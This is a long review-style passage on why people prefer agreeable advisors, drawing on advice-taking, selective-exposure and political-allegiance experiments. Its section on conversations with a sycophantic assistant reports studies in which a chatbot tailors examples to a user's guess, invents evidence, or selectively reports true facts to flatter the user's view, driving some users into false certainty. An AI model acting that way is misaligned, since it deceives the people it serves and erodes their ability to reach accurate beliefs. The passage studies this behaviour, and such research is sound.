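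Yaniv and colleagues concluded that people respond to consensus and neglect where it comes from. But Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, pointed out that the interdependent opinions were closer than the independent ones both to each other and to the participant's own first estimate. They added a condition in which the advisors agreed with each other but not with the participant, and found that confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's estimate. The increase in confidence that Yaniv and colleagues had found was therefore mainly a response to being agreed with, and only secondarily to consensus among advisors.

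People can misread consensus even when their own estimate is not involved. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from several reports that all relied on one source. This happened even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable.

It is reasonable for people to become somewhat more confident when a good advisor agrees with them, as in the experiments that Soll, Palley and Rader report in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, but it is a mistake for them to become any more confident when the advisor is only repeating their opinion.

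### Models of conversations with a sycophantic assistant

Two papers from February 2026 extend this reasoning from single answers to whole conversations. Both describe users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief. The researchers wanted to know whether sycophancy could mislead someone with no tendency towards wishful thinking.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user trying to work out a rule or pattern. The user has seen some initial data, considers several hypotheses and tells the assistant one of them, chosen at random in proportion to how likely the user thinks it is. An unbiased assistant would reply with an example from the real world. With enough such examples, the user would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses. A sycophantic assistant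 instead replies with an example of what the user would see if the stated hypothesis were true, and the user updates their beliefs as if the example were a real observation.

Batista and Griffiths prove that when an assistant samples examples from the user's hypothesis, the user's beliefs do not change on average. The user states hypothesis h* with probability p(h*), and the assistant produces example d with probability p(d | h*). Across all the hypotheses the user might state, d appears with probability Σ p(d | h*) p(h*). This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′). When the new belief is averaged over all possible examples, the two sums cancel and leave p(h), the belief the user started with.

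Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose 100 users each think a false hypothesis is 60% likely and the true one 40% likely. After a long conversation with the sycophantic assistant, about 60 of them will be nearly certain of the false hypothesis and about 40 nearly certain of the true one. The average belief in the false hypothesis is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing even though almost everyone in it now feels sure.

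The result about averages depends on users stating hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 users stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, they would all receive examples of the false hypothesis and the average would move away from the truth. The model also assumes that the user never suspects the assistant and that the assistant's replies contain evidence, or something that looks like evidence, so it doesn't cover simple praise.

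Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment with 557 people, based on a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was "three even numbers". In each of three rounds, they told an AI system (GPT-5.1) their guess, rated how likely the guess was to be right, and saw another sequence. The researchers varied how the AI chose the sequences.

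| How the AI chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Under a fifth set of instructions, the AI praised participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The default AI, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request for examples that support it, so the default AI's responses may not have been attempts to please anyone.

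Participants did best with the random sequences, which did not depend on their guesses. A sequence that contradicts one guess may still fit a similar wrong guess. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increasing by two" but not "increasing even numbers". Random sequences also lowered confidence the most, which was appropriate because most participants in that group still had the wrong rule.

The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery, because discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and contradicting versions. About 16% of people in the random condition did not give a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% in the confirming condition, so some of the people who struggled most may be missing from the results. The task was also short and the stakes were low. People may respond differently to questions about their health or politics.

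### Why true facts and warnings may not be enough

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model an assistant that sometimes passes on real evidence. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

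The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices one of the two opinions at random, with probability proportional to their belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. With probability π it gives a sycophantic reply, reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced and making up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes that every report is truthful and chosen at random.

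Each report multiplies the user's odds by 3/2 in favour of one claim or the other. To become 99% confident in the false claim, the user has to hear 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π. The spiral occurred in less than 1% of conversations with an honest chatbot, significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of conversations at π = 1. At that level, the chatbot's reports bear no relation to the truth, and the user becomes certain of whichever claim the conversation happens to favour.

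For comparison, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero. Random falsehoods can mislead a user, but they don't become more one-sided as the user's belief grows stronger.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and has two pieces of real evidence to choose from. If the user voices the false opinion, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one piece points that way, which is 64% of the time. If the user voices the true opinion, the chatbot reports evidence for the false one only when both pieces point that way, which is 16% of the time. An undecided user therefore hears evidence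 for the false claim 40% of the time, the same as with an honest chatbot. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, most of what the chatbot reports will support it, even though all of it is true.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer from its replies how sycophantic it is. This user was much safer. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but they became rarer from about 0.6 up, where the flattery was easy to detect. For such a user, a moderately sycophantic chatbot can be more dangerous than an extreme one because it is useful often enough to keep the user's trust. Informed users were misled more often when the chatbot could report only true facts than when it could make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to spot.

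An informed user, who starts at 50% confidence and correctly understands how the chatbot works, will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considered equally likely beforehand. This limit follows from Bayes' rule. The risk to each person is therefore small, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. The limit does not apply to the uninformed user, who is "ideal" only in the narrow sense of reasoning perfectly from a false belief about the chatbot.

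Real assistants are hard to place on the model's scale of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is roughly 50% to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Those tests used mathematical and medical questions, and Batista and Griffiths report that the assistants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often an assistant picks its evidence to please the user over a long conversation.

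Chandra and colleagues also argue that if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people must be at least as vulnerable. This doesn't follow in every case. A stubborn person who ignores the chatbot can't spiral, and the egocentric discounting found in advice experiments would slow the spiral. But people who discount disagreement more than agreement could spiral faster than the simulated user.

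Both models also leave out much of what protects people in practice. In both, the user has only one source of information, never finds out whether a belief was right, and can't switch advisors.

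## Choosing between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one

Being able to switch advisors protects people only if they tend to move to better ones. Research on political news is mixed on whether they do. Jaquiery and Yeung describe moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them, but only weak evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree. People also follow the news for reasons other than accuracy, such as belonging to a community that shares their views. Experiments with factual questions remove most of those other reasons.

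### Nine experiments on choosing an advisor

Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine online experiments and analysed the choices of 360 people. In each experiment, participants got to know two computerised advisors in turn, then chose between them on each question.

The experiments paired advisors in three ways: a more accurate one with a less accurate one, a more agreeable one with a less agreeable one of similar accuracy, and an accurate one with an agreeable one. Each pairing appeared in three experiments, one using the dots task without feedback and two using the dates task, one with feedback and one without. Participants had 60 trials to get to know each advisor in the dots task and at most 15 in the dates task, where any feedback came before they began choosing.

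The table shows the average share of choices that went to the first advisor named in each row, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A share of 50% means no average preference. Each figure is based on 28 to 64 people.

| Pairing | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate v less accurate | 57% (52–61) | 45% (33–57) | 67% (57–78) |
| More agreeable v less agreeable | 61% (57–65) | 63% (53–73) | 52% (42–62) |
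| Agreeable v accurate | 46% (38–54) | 51% (39–64) | 17% (8–25) |

Without feedback, participants could tell the more accurate advisor from the less accurate one in the dots task but not in the dates task. Jaquiery and Yeung think the dates task gave participants too little information to distinguish the advisors. It was harder and had fewer trials, and the two advisors' agreement rates differed by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 8 in the dots task. With feedback, participants in the dates task did favour the more accurate advisor, and the rise from 45% to 67% was statistically significant.

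The second row is the clearest evidence that people like agreement. In the dots task, both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants on 77% of trials and the other on 52%. Participants picked the more agreeable one 61% of the time. In the dates task, the share was similar without feedback and close to even with feedback.

The difference between 63% and 52% was not significant (p = 0.14), so these two experiments don't show that feedback removed the preference. They had only 35 and 39 participants, whose preferences varied widely. The more agreeable advisor in the dates task was also slightly less accurate, at about 67% compared with 71%, so participants who got feedback had a small reason to avoid it.

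The last row compares an accurate advisor with an agreeable one. In the dots task, the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time. The agreeable advisor agreed with them 80% of the time but was right only 63% of the time, less often than the participants themselves, who got 71% of their first answers right. In the learning phase, participants' accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points after advice from the accurate advisor and fell by about 1 point after advice from the agreeable one.

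People without feedback did not pick the agreeable advisor more often, although *Psychology of advisor choice*, the thesis chapter on these experiments, predicted that they would. They chose it 46% of the time in one task and 51% in the other, neither distinguishable from an even split. People with feedback chose it 17% of the time, which was the strongest average preference in any of the nine experiments.

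Participants split evenly between the two advisors on average, but their individual choices varied widely. Some chose the accurate advisor every time, some the agreeable one every time, and the rest were spread out in between. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that strong, opposite preferences in two groups may have cancelled out in the average. People may also settle on a favourite for arbitrary reasons when they can't tell which advisor is better. Each person took part in only one experiment, so the data can't show whether a preference for agreement is a stable trait.

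Another possible explanation is that participants gave the dots advisors little credit for agreeing with answers they were unsure of. In the first two pairings, participants preferred the advisor that agreed with more of their correct answers (80% v 60% in the first and 84% v 66% in the second). In the third, both advisors were programmed to agree with 80% of correct answers, and the agreeable one differed only in endorsing more mistakes. People tend to be less sure of their mistakes, so this extra agreement may have counted for little, which would fit the confidence-weighted rule that Pescetelli and Yeung proposed. But this is an inference from three experiments, and the 45% in the dates task doesn't fit it.

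Without feedback, participants on average did not prefer agreement to accuracy, but greater accuracy also did little to make them choose an advisor. In the dates version of the third pairing, participants placed a marker on a timeline. The accurate advisor missed the true year by about 4 years on average and the agreeable one by about 16, yet participants without feedback chose them equally often.

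### The expert and the charlatan

The economists Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues found a much stronger preference for agreement in *The Expert and The Charlatan* (2020). They gave 272 students 11 multiple-choice questions on economics. One question asked how likely a randomly chosen undergraduate would be to win a merit-based scholarship if they applied, given that 5% of applicants get it. The correct answer is less than 5%, presumably because the usual applicants are stronger than a random student, but the most popular answer is 5%.

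After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisors. The "expert" was right 85% of the time in most sessions. The "charlatan" always gave the answer that had been most popular in an earlier survey of laypeople, which was correct for 6 of the 11 questions. Participants knew how accurate each advisor was but not which was which. They then chose one advisor to answer all the questions again on their behalf, and most participants were paid according to its score.

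Only 15% of the first 69 participants chose the expert. The other 203 also learned how the charlatan picked its answers, and 28% of them chose the expert. The difference between the groups was not significant.

The second group had enough information to do better. Suppose a participant is right 47% of the time, which was the average in the first group. With four options per question, the participant and the expert agree when both are right, or when both make the same one of three possible mistakes:

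0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15/3 = 0.43

The participant should therefore expect to agree with the expert on about 43% of questions and with the charlatan on about 63%. The second figure is the average share of people in the survey who gave the popular answer, which the second group knew. A participant who worked this out would pick the advisor who agreed with them less. By the same formula, participants would have to answer about 73% of questions correctly to expect more agreement with the expert than with the charlatan.

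Participants then went through the questions again, but this time they learned each correct answer and could switch advisors before the next question. By the last question, 46% of the first group and 52% of the second had the expert answering for them. The improvement was large, but Alysandratos and colleagues calculate that someone who updated by Bayes' rule would typically have identified the expert after three to five questions. About half the participants readily switched to whichever advisor had the better record. The others were slower to give up their first choice, and a few never did.

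The feedback showed only the correct answer and the current advisor's answer, so participants had to remember what the other advisor had recommended earlier to compare the two. In some sessions, the charlatan did at least as well as the expert by chance. When the researchers excluded those sessions, about 60% of participants ended up with the expert.

In a larger follow-up, *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) asked 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex, ten questions with two options each. The expert was now always right, which removed the element of luck. The other advisor, the "populist", gave the most popular answers and was right on four questions. Participants knew all this except which advisor was which, and they saw both advisors' answers in a table next to their own. They earned £3.15 for choosing the expert and £1.05 for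 choosing the populist.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 200. The first group got no further information, and 32.5% chose the expert. The second group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which is usually enough to identify the expert with certainty. For example, someone who got five answers right must agree with an advisor who is always right on exactly five questions, so if one advisor agrees with them on five and the other on seven, the first is the expert. Even so, only 42% chose the expert. The third group got the same information about a stranger's answers instead of their own, and 34% chose the expert.

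Overconfidence explains much of the first group's result. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing, but they were often sure of their wrong answers. On one question, their average confidence was above 80%, although fewer than 30% answered correctly. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to participants' stated confidence and found that, by that measure, only 28.5% of the first group should have chosen the expert. Most of the group therefore chose sensibly given how much they thought they knew.

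The other two groups knew the true score, so they didn't have that excuse. Liking to be agreed with doesn't explain why the third group did badly either, because the populist agreed with someone else. Most participants seem to have assumed that the advisor who agrees more must be the better one. Leaving out ties, 85% of the first group, 63% of the second and 68% of the third chose in line with this rule. The rule fails here because the populist was designed to share the public's mistakes.

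These results are hard to reconcile with the even split that Jaquiery and Yeung found. The size of the difference in agreement can't explain the discrepancy. Judging by their answers to each question, people in the first group agreed with the populist about 69% of the time and with the expert about 52%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap between the agreeable and accurate advisors in the dots task was the same.

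The way participants learned about the advisors may matter more. The economics participants had a table of all ten answers and could count the matches, while participants in the dots task had to form an impression over 120 trials. The economics participants also knew that one advisor was much better than the other and had one chance to find it, which probably encouraged them to look for a rule. The economists also chose questions on which experts agreed, and many of the answers were counterintuitive. On subjects where popular opinion is more reliable, an advisor who repeats it would do less harm.

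### Choosing between biased sources

People may also pick the wrong source even when they know exactly how each one works. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) tested this with 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants saw a basket of 20 green and orange balls and had to guess the colour of one drawn at random, for a chance to win $10. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisors. They knew how many balls were each colour and how often each advisor would give each reply.

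The advisors were biased in one of two ways. In half of the 12 main problems, they sometimes gave false reports. The green-leaning advisor always reported a green ball correctly but called an orange ball "green" 30% of the time. The orange-leaning advisor did the reverse. In the other half, they never gave false reports but sometimes gave no answer. The green-leaning advisor identified 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the orange-leaning advisor did the reverse.

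Suppose 15 of the 20 balls are green, so someone who always guesses green is right 75% of the time. The table shows how often a participant would be right if they made the best use of each advisor.

| | Green-leaning advisor (fits the participant's expectation) | Orange-leaning advisor (goes against it) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisors sometimes give false reports | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Advisors sometimes give no answer | 82.5% | 92.5% |

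When advisors can give false reports, the green-leaning one is better because it misleads the participant only when the ball is orange, which is rare. When advisors can withhold a report but not falsify it, the orange-leaning one is better because the participant will guess green without a report, and this advisor is more likely to reveal an orange ball. Choosing the advisor who tends to agree is therefore the right policy in half of the problems.

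Participants chose the better advisor 64% of the time when advisors could give false reports and 52% when advisors could stay silent. They did understand the task, since they chose correctly 89% of the time in two control problems where both advisors leaned the same way and one was plainly more informative.

Most people followed a consistent rule. Charness and colleagues could classify 81% of participants by their pattern of choices, using a statistical model. Of those, 37% chose well in both kinds of problem, and 34% sought confirmation, always choosing the advisor that leaned towards the more likely colour. These groups made up roughly 30% and 28% of all participants. Another 17% of those classified always chose the advisor that leaned the other way, and 12% chose whichever was more likely to give a conclusive answer. A stricter method counted only people who followed a rule without exception.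 Under that method, confirmation-seekers outnumbered those who chose well by 47% to 28%, but only 31% of participants could be classified.

Participants had no cherished belief to protect, because nobody has a stake in the colour of a ball and the more likely colour changed from one problem to the next. They also knew how accurate both advisors were, so they had no reason to suspect a disagreeing one of incompetence. The most likely explanation is faulty reasoning. When participants wrote advice for future players, many confirmation-seekers argued that an advisor should be most accurate about the colour most likely to come up. They overlooked that a person who already expects green gains most from learning when the ball is orange.

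People who did better on logic and reasoning questions were more likely to choose well. In the top quarter of scores, 52% of participants chose well and 14% sought confirmation, compared with 13% and 30% in the bottom quarter.

About half the participants also took part in a second stage, where the experimenters assigned the advisors. Confirmation-seekers could use advice they would not have chosen, and made much better guesses with the more informative advisor than with the other one. Charness and colleagues estimate that these people would have achieved 77% of the possible improvement in their guesses if they had always had the better advisor, compared with the 41% they achieved with the advisors they chose.

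People also use shortcuts other than seeking confirmation. In a later experiment on biased sources, Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that people tend to consult the more reliable source even when it is less informative for the decision they face. The sources' bias in both experiments was fixed in advance, unlike a sycophantic advisor's, which depends on what the person says. Participants in the Santa Barbara experiment also got no feedback between rounds, so we can't tell from it whether experience would have corrected their mistakes.

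### What feedback should change

Together, these experiments suggest that selection pressure towards agreement in AI assistants should be strong where users can't check the answers and weak where they can. A programmer who asks for a short piece of code can run it and see whether it works. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, or which side was right in an argument, may never find out whether the answer was good.

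The second half of the prediction has better support than the first. When the agreeable advisor was much less accurate, feedback cut its share from 51% to 17%, a significant difference even with only 60 people across the two experiments. Without feedback, people favoured the more agreeable of two similarly accurate advisors, but when they had to choose between agreement and accuracy, they split evenly in one set of experiments and mostly chose agreement in the other. Even if users split evenly, a developer would have little reason to make an assistant more accurate, because users wouldn't notice the improvement.

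Feedback will probably also be slow to steer people toward the accurate advisor in some cases. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants learned the correct answer right after each question, and one advisor's errors were about four times as large as the other's. In the charlatan experiment, where comparing advisors took more effort, about half the participants still had the wrong advisor at the end. Outside the laboratory, results often arrive late and have several possible causes, so users may not connect a bad outcome with the advice that led to it. People who could check an answer but don't are in the same position as participants who got no feedback.

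If two assistants are right equally often and one is more agreeable, checking their answers gives users no reason to avoid the agreeable one. The prediction therefore applies only to assistants that give up accuracy in order to agree. It would be wrong if users who regularly see the correct answers kept choosing such an assistant over a more accurate one, or if users who never see them were no more drawn to it than users who do.

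## What people want from advice besides accuracy

In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, participants who got feedback still gave advisors some credit for agreeing with them. This suggests that people don't choose agreeable advisors only because they mistake agreement for accuracy. People also ask for advice because they want encouragement or are nervous about a decision they have half made. In those cases, an advisor's track record may matter little to them.

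Motives other than accuracy are hard to distinguish from honest mistakes about who gives accurate advice. Someone who always consults a friend with the same politics may enjoy talking to the friend, or may think the friend has better judgement. If they are mistaken about the friend's judgement, evidence of the friend's errors should change whom they ask, but it may not if they enjoy the conversation.

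### Reassurance

In *Motivated Advice Seeking* (2025), Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer of the University of Pennsylvania argue that people often ask for advice to feel better about an option they already favour. Their five studies used controlled experiments and requests for advice posted on Reddit. The decisions involved included quitting a job, covering medical bills and renovating a kitchen, according to the Irish Times' *The truth about financial advice* (2025).

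TEBI's *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), an article on an investment website run by a content-marketing firm, reports that participants in one experiment were 43% more likely to seek advice from someone they expected to recommend their preferred option. It also reports that when people described their own dilemmas, they gave an average of 0.32 more reasons for the option they preferred than for the alternatives. Advisors correctly identified the preferred option 63% of the time and recommended it 70% of the time. People who received the advice they wanted became more confident, were more satisfied and rated the advice more useful, whether or not it improved the decision.

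"43% more likely" would mean a split of about 59 to 41 between two advisors, which is close to the preference for the more agreeable advisor in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments without feedback.

These results fit a desire for reassurance, but most of them have other explanations too. Someone who believes quitting is the right decision will think a friend who would say so has good judgement. People can also usually think of more reasons for an option they prefer, so they may list more reasons for it without meaning to steer anyone. And the preferred option will sometimes be the better one, in which case an advisor who recommends it is just giving good advice. The paper was still under review in 2025, according to Gordon's CV.

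A cleaner test would be to offer people advice after they make an irreversible decision. The advice could no longer improve the decision, so anyone who still preferred a supportive advisor would probably want comfort.

### Warmth

The singing contest *The Voice* provides an unusual record of people choosing advisors when a lot depends on the choice. Four coaches listen to each singer with their backs turned, and those who want to work with the singer turn around. If more than one turns, the singer talks to them briefly and picks one.

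In *The unexpected power of positivity*, Julia Hur, Rachel Ruttan and Catherine Shea (2020) analyzed four early seasons of *The Voice*, a televised contest in which singers choose their coaches. The more enthusiasm a coach expressed, the more likely the singer was to choose that coach. A coach's record with earlier contestants mattered less, according to Medical Xpress' *Do you want a cheerleader or a critic?* (2020).

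People don't expect to choose advisors for their enthusiasm. Aspiring contestants whom the researchers interviewed in the queue to apply for the show ranked enthusiasm well below experience and expertise. NYU Shanghai's *Research: When it Comes to Selecting Advisors* reports that people recruited online made similar predictions, even when the possible advisors were about equally expert.

The people in the queue were not the ones who later chose a coach on stage, so the comparison is loose. Hur and colleagues therefore compared predicted and actual choices directly in an experiment on advice about interpersonal skills at work. Participants again underestimated how much an advisor's positivity would influence them.

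Choosing an enthusiastic coach on *The Voice* may be sensible. All four coaches are successful musicians, so differences in expertise are probably small. Coaches also decide which of their singers survive the early rounds, so a coach's enthusiasm is useful information about a singer's prospects. The television data can't show whether singers choose enthusiastic coaches for these reasons or because they like feeling wanted.

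The last experiment tested whether an advisor's enthusiasm helps people improve. The researchers recruited 195 people who wanted to sing better and had them sing Journey's "Don't Stop Believin'" twice. In between, each singer got feedback from a randomly assigned professional musician. Singers performed better the second time if their advisor had expertise in vocal music, but their advisor's enthusiasm made no difference.

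Random assignment makes this good evidence about a single round of feedback, but weaker evidence about a student who has to practise for months and might give up without encouragement. Still, someone who picks the warmest advisor hoping to improve quickly is likely to be disappointed.

Surveys are also a poor guide to which advisors people will choose, because people's predictions differ from their actual choices. If a developer asks users what they want from an assistant, the users will probably say a lot about expertise and too little about warmth.

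### Similarity

A shared taste in soft drinks affects whose advice people follow, although they learn even less about an advisor from it than from enthusiasm. In *Information Resonance*, Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp (2026) asked 300 people to make 25 choices between pairs of similar options, including charities, books, investment funds and answers to obscure true-or-false questions. A different stranger recommended each option, and participants learned one way the two strangers differed. For example, a dog person might recommend one charity and a cat person the other.

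The strangers were real people from an earlier stage of the experiment. The researchers matched facts to choices at random and, to hide the study's purpose, asked participants about their own traits only after they had chosen. One in ten participants had a randomly selected choice carried out, which could mean a $10 donation, a free book or $5 for a right answer.

Participants followed the stranger who was like them, rather than the other stranger, 64.7% of the time. The table shows this rate for each type of trait.

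| Type of shared trait | Example | Choices that followed the similar stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Whether John F. Kennedy's assassin acted alone | 71.5% |
| Preferences | Coke or Pepsi | 68.2% |
| Demographics | Race or gender | 63.7% |
| Childhood experiences | Practising a sport for at least five years | 61.1% |
| Personality | Extrovert or introvert | 59.1% |

Shared beliefs had the largest effect. An advisor who agrees with a person about one subject apparently gains influence over that person's decisions on unrelated subjects.

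Participants followed similar people even though similarity was mostly a poor guide to shared preferences. In the earlier stage, traits such as being a dog person mostly did not predict which options people chose, and participants did not rely more on the traits that were better predictors. They also followed similar people 62% of the time on true-or-false questions, where a shared taste has no obvious bearing on who is right. That rate was only slightly lower than for the other types of choice.

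Malmendier and colleagues deliberately chose options that were hard to tell apart, so a participant with no opinion lost nothing by siding with the fellow Pepsi drinker. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that people would give up much accuracy to follow someone like themselves. The effect was somewhat smaller among participants who clicked for more information about the options, which suggests that some people relied on similarity instead of researching the options.

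Malmendier and colleagues model the effect as a discount on information from people who are different. They multiply each report's normal weight under Bayes' rule by a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the person reporting has the same traits as the recipient and falls as their differences grow. Suppose a person expects an investment to break even. A similar person reports gaining $30 on it, and a dissimilar one reports losing $30. If the initial expectation and the two reports deserve equal weight, the person should still expect to break even. Someone who halves the weight of the dissimilar person's report will instead expect a gain of (0 + 30 − 15)/2.5 = $6.

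In the model, this discount matters more when people can choose from more sources. Someone with unusual views used to learn mostly from neighbours, who tended to be more conventional. Social media lets them find many people with similar views, whose reports then outweigh those of neighbours and outside experts.

### Political allegiance

People might follow others like themselves because they prefer their company or because they mistakenly believe in their ability. Malmendier and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but research on political allegiance has tried to.

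Marks and colleagues (2019) let participants learn other people's political opinions and see how well those people sorted geometric shapes. Participants then chose whom to consult on further shapes, with money at stake. They tended to choose people who shared their politics and wrongly believed those people were better at sorting shapes, despite having seen how well each person performed.

*Sincere or motivated?* (Zhang and Rand, 2023) used payments to separate people's beliefs about an advisor's accuracy from their dislike of the advisor. In the study, 3,206 Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of ten nonpolitical news headlines from 1 to 7, including one about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. After each rating, they saw the rating of someone who had voted for either Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and could revise their own. Some participants could earn up to $0.01 for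 their final rating, and others up to $10.

The advisor's rating always matched the average of three professional fact-checkers, so participants would earn the most by copying it. Someone who thinks a Trump voter is probably right but dislikes siding with one might ignore the advice when only a cent is at stake, but doing so is expensive when the stake is $10. Someone who thinks Trump voters are bad at judging headlines will discount their advice in both cases.

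Democrats moved less towards advice from Republicans than towards advice from Democrats. Zhang and Rand calculated that the shift was 69% smaller with a Republican advisor in the low-stakes condition. Republicans showed no significant bias. Raising the stakes did not significantly narrow the gap among Democrats, which counts against dislike of Republicans as the main cause.

Participants also estimated which party's voters had done better in an earlier round of the task. Both sides favoured their own, Democrats much more strongly, although the two groups had been almost equally accurate. Offering $10 for a correct answer did not change these estimates either, so participants seem to have believed them.

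The beliefs were easy to shift. Participants who learned that the other party's voters had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons moved about 19 percentage points in that party's favour, and those who learned that their own side had done better moved about 12 points towards it. Zhang and Rand did not test whether participants then took more advice from the other side.

Ten dollars may be too little to overcome a strong dislike. The study also ran from 12 January to 9 February 2021, shortly after the attack on the US Capitol, when Democrats' opinion of Trump voters may have been unusually low. Even so, this is the best evidence that at least one apparent preference for like-minded advisors is mostly a factual mistake that feedback can correct.

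### Seeking support without avoiding criticism

Selective exposure is the tendency to prefer information that supports one's existing views. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart et al., 2009) combined the results of 91 studies with almost 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for supportive information, with a standardised difference of 0.36. The odds of choosing supportive over opposing information were nearly two to one.

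Hart and colleagues found that people had a stronger preference for support when a view was tied to their values or they held it with conviction. The preference was weaker when they were already confident they were right or had just received support. This pattern fits a desire for reassurance better than a mistake about who is accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung's heuristic implies that people who judge sources by whether they agree should find agreement more persuasive when they are sure of the answer, but confident people looked for support less.

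When opposing information was useful for something people were trying to do, they tended to choose it over information that supported their views. For instance, someone preparing for a debate has good reason to read the other side's arguments.

Investors have a reason to look for opposing information, since a mistaken view can cost them money. In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) studied about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network where investors discuss shares. Users who said they were bullish about a share, meaning they expected its price to rise, were five times as likely as bearish users to follow another user who was bullish about it. Over 50 days, the bulls saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than the bears did.

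Even professional investors showed this preference for agreement, and it was strongest among those who traded on their beliefs. Beliefs formed in these like-minded circles were also associated with lower returns. Investors can see how their shares perform every day, so feedback alone evidently doesn't stop people from seeking agreement. But a share can rise for reasons unrelated to the advice, so its price is a poor check on the advisor.

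Looking for support is also different from avoiding criticism, and Jaquiery and Yeung describe only weak evidence that people avoid criticism. Garrett (2009) tracked which stories 727 readers of two partisan news sites chose to read. Readers were more likely to open a story they expected to support their opinions, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge those opinions. Once they opened a challenging story, they showed no sign of abandoning it.

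People may even prefer advice that goes against their own leaning if it appeals to their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants chose among AI advisors whose recommendations and reasons each did or didn't fit the participant's values. Participants chose advisors that matched them on both less often than advisors that appealed to their values but recommended the option those values didn't favour. When both advisors recommended the option that participants' values favoured, the advisors' reasons made no detectable difference to the choice (a gap of 1.9 percentage points). The researchers suggest that people may want to hear the case for an alternative, as long as it rests on values they share.

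This result suggests that people don't always want to hear "yes". An advisor can support someone by taking their concerns seriously without endorsing their decision. That may satisfy many people who seem to want agreement.

### How people reveal the answer they want

An advisor has to know what people think in order to agree with them. In the standard laboratory experiment, the advisor never sees the first answer of the person being advised, but elsewhere people often tell advisors what they think, much as they type search terms slanted toward what they already believe.

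Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) studied requests for quantitative advice, such as an estimate of cost or time. Between 20% and 50% of the requests, depending on the sample, included a number that reflected the seeker's own thinking. Across five experiments with 6,981 participants, people were more likely to include such a number when they wanted to impress the advisor and less likely when they wanted to avoid influencing the answer.

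People made a better impression when they included their own estimate in a request for advice. But Reif and colleagues found that these people benefited less from averaging the advice with their estimate, because the advisor's answer shared some of their errors.

For example, suppose a repair will cost $1,200 and the owner guesses $800. A friend who doesn't know the owner's guess says $1,400. The average of the two guesses is $1,100, which is $100 too low. If the owner had mentioned the $800, the friend might have said $1,000. That answer is as accurate as $1,400, since both miss by $200, but it is much less useful to the owner because the average is now $900, which is $300 too low.

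People who discount advice lose even more when the advisor shifts towards their view. Suppose the seeker and the advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors that average zero. If the seeker moves 30% of the way towards the advice, the variance of their error falls to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of its original level. But if the advisor first hears the seeker's number and moves 30% of the way towards it, the advisor's own view makes up only 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the final answer. The variance then falls only to 0.79² + 0.21² = 67%, because the seeker's estimate is counted both in the advice and in the seeker's response to it.

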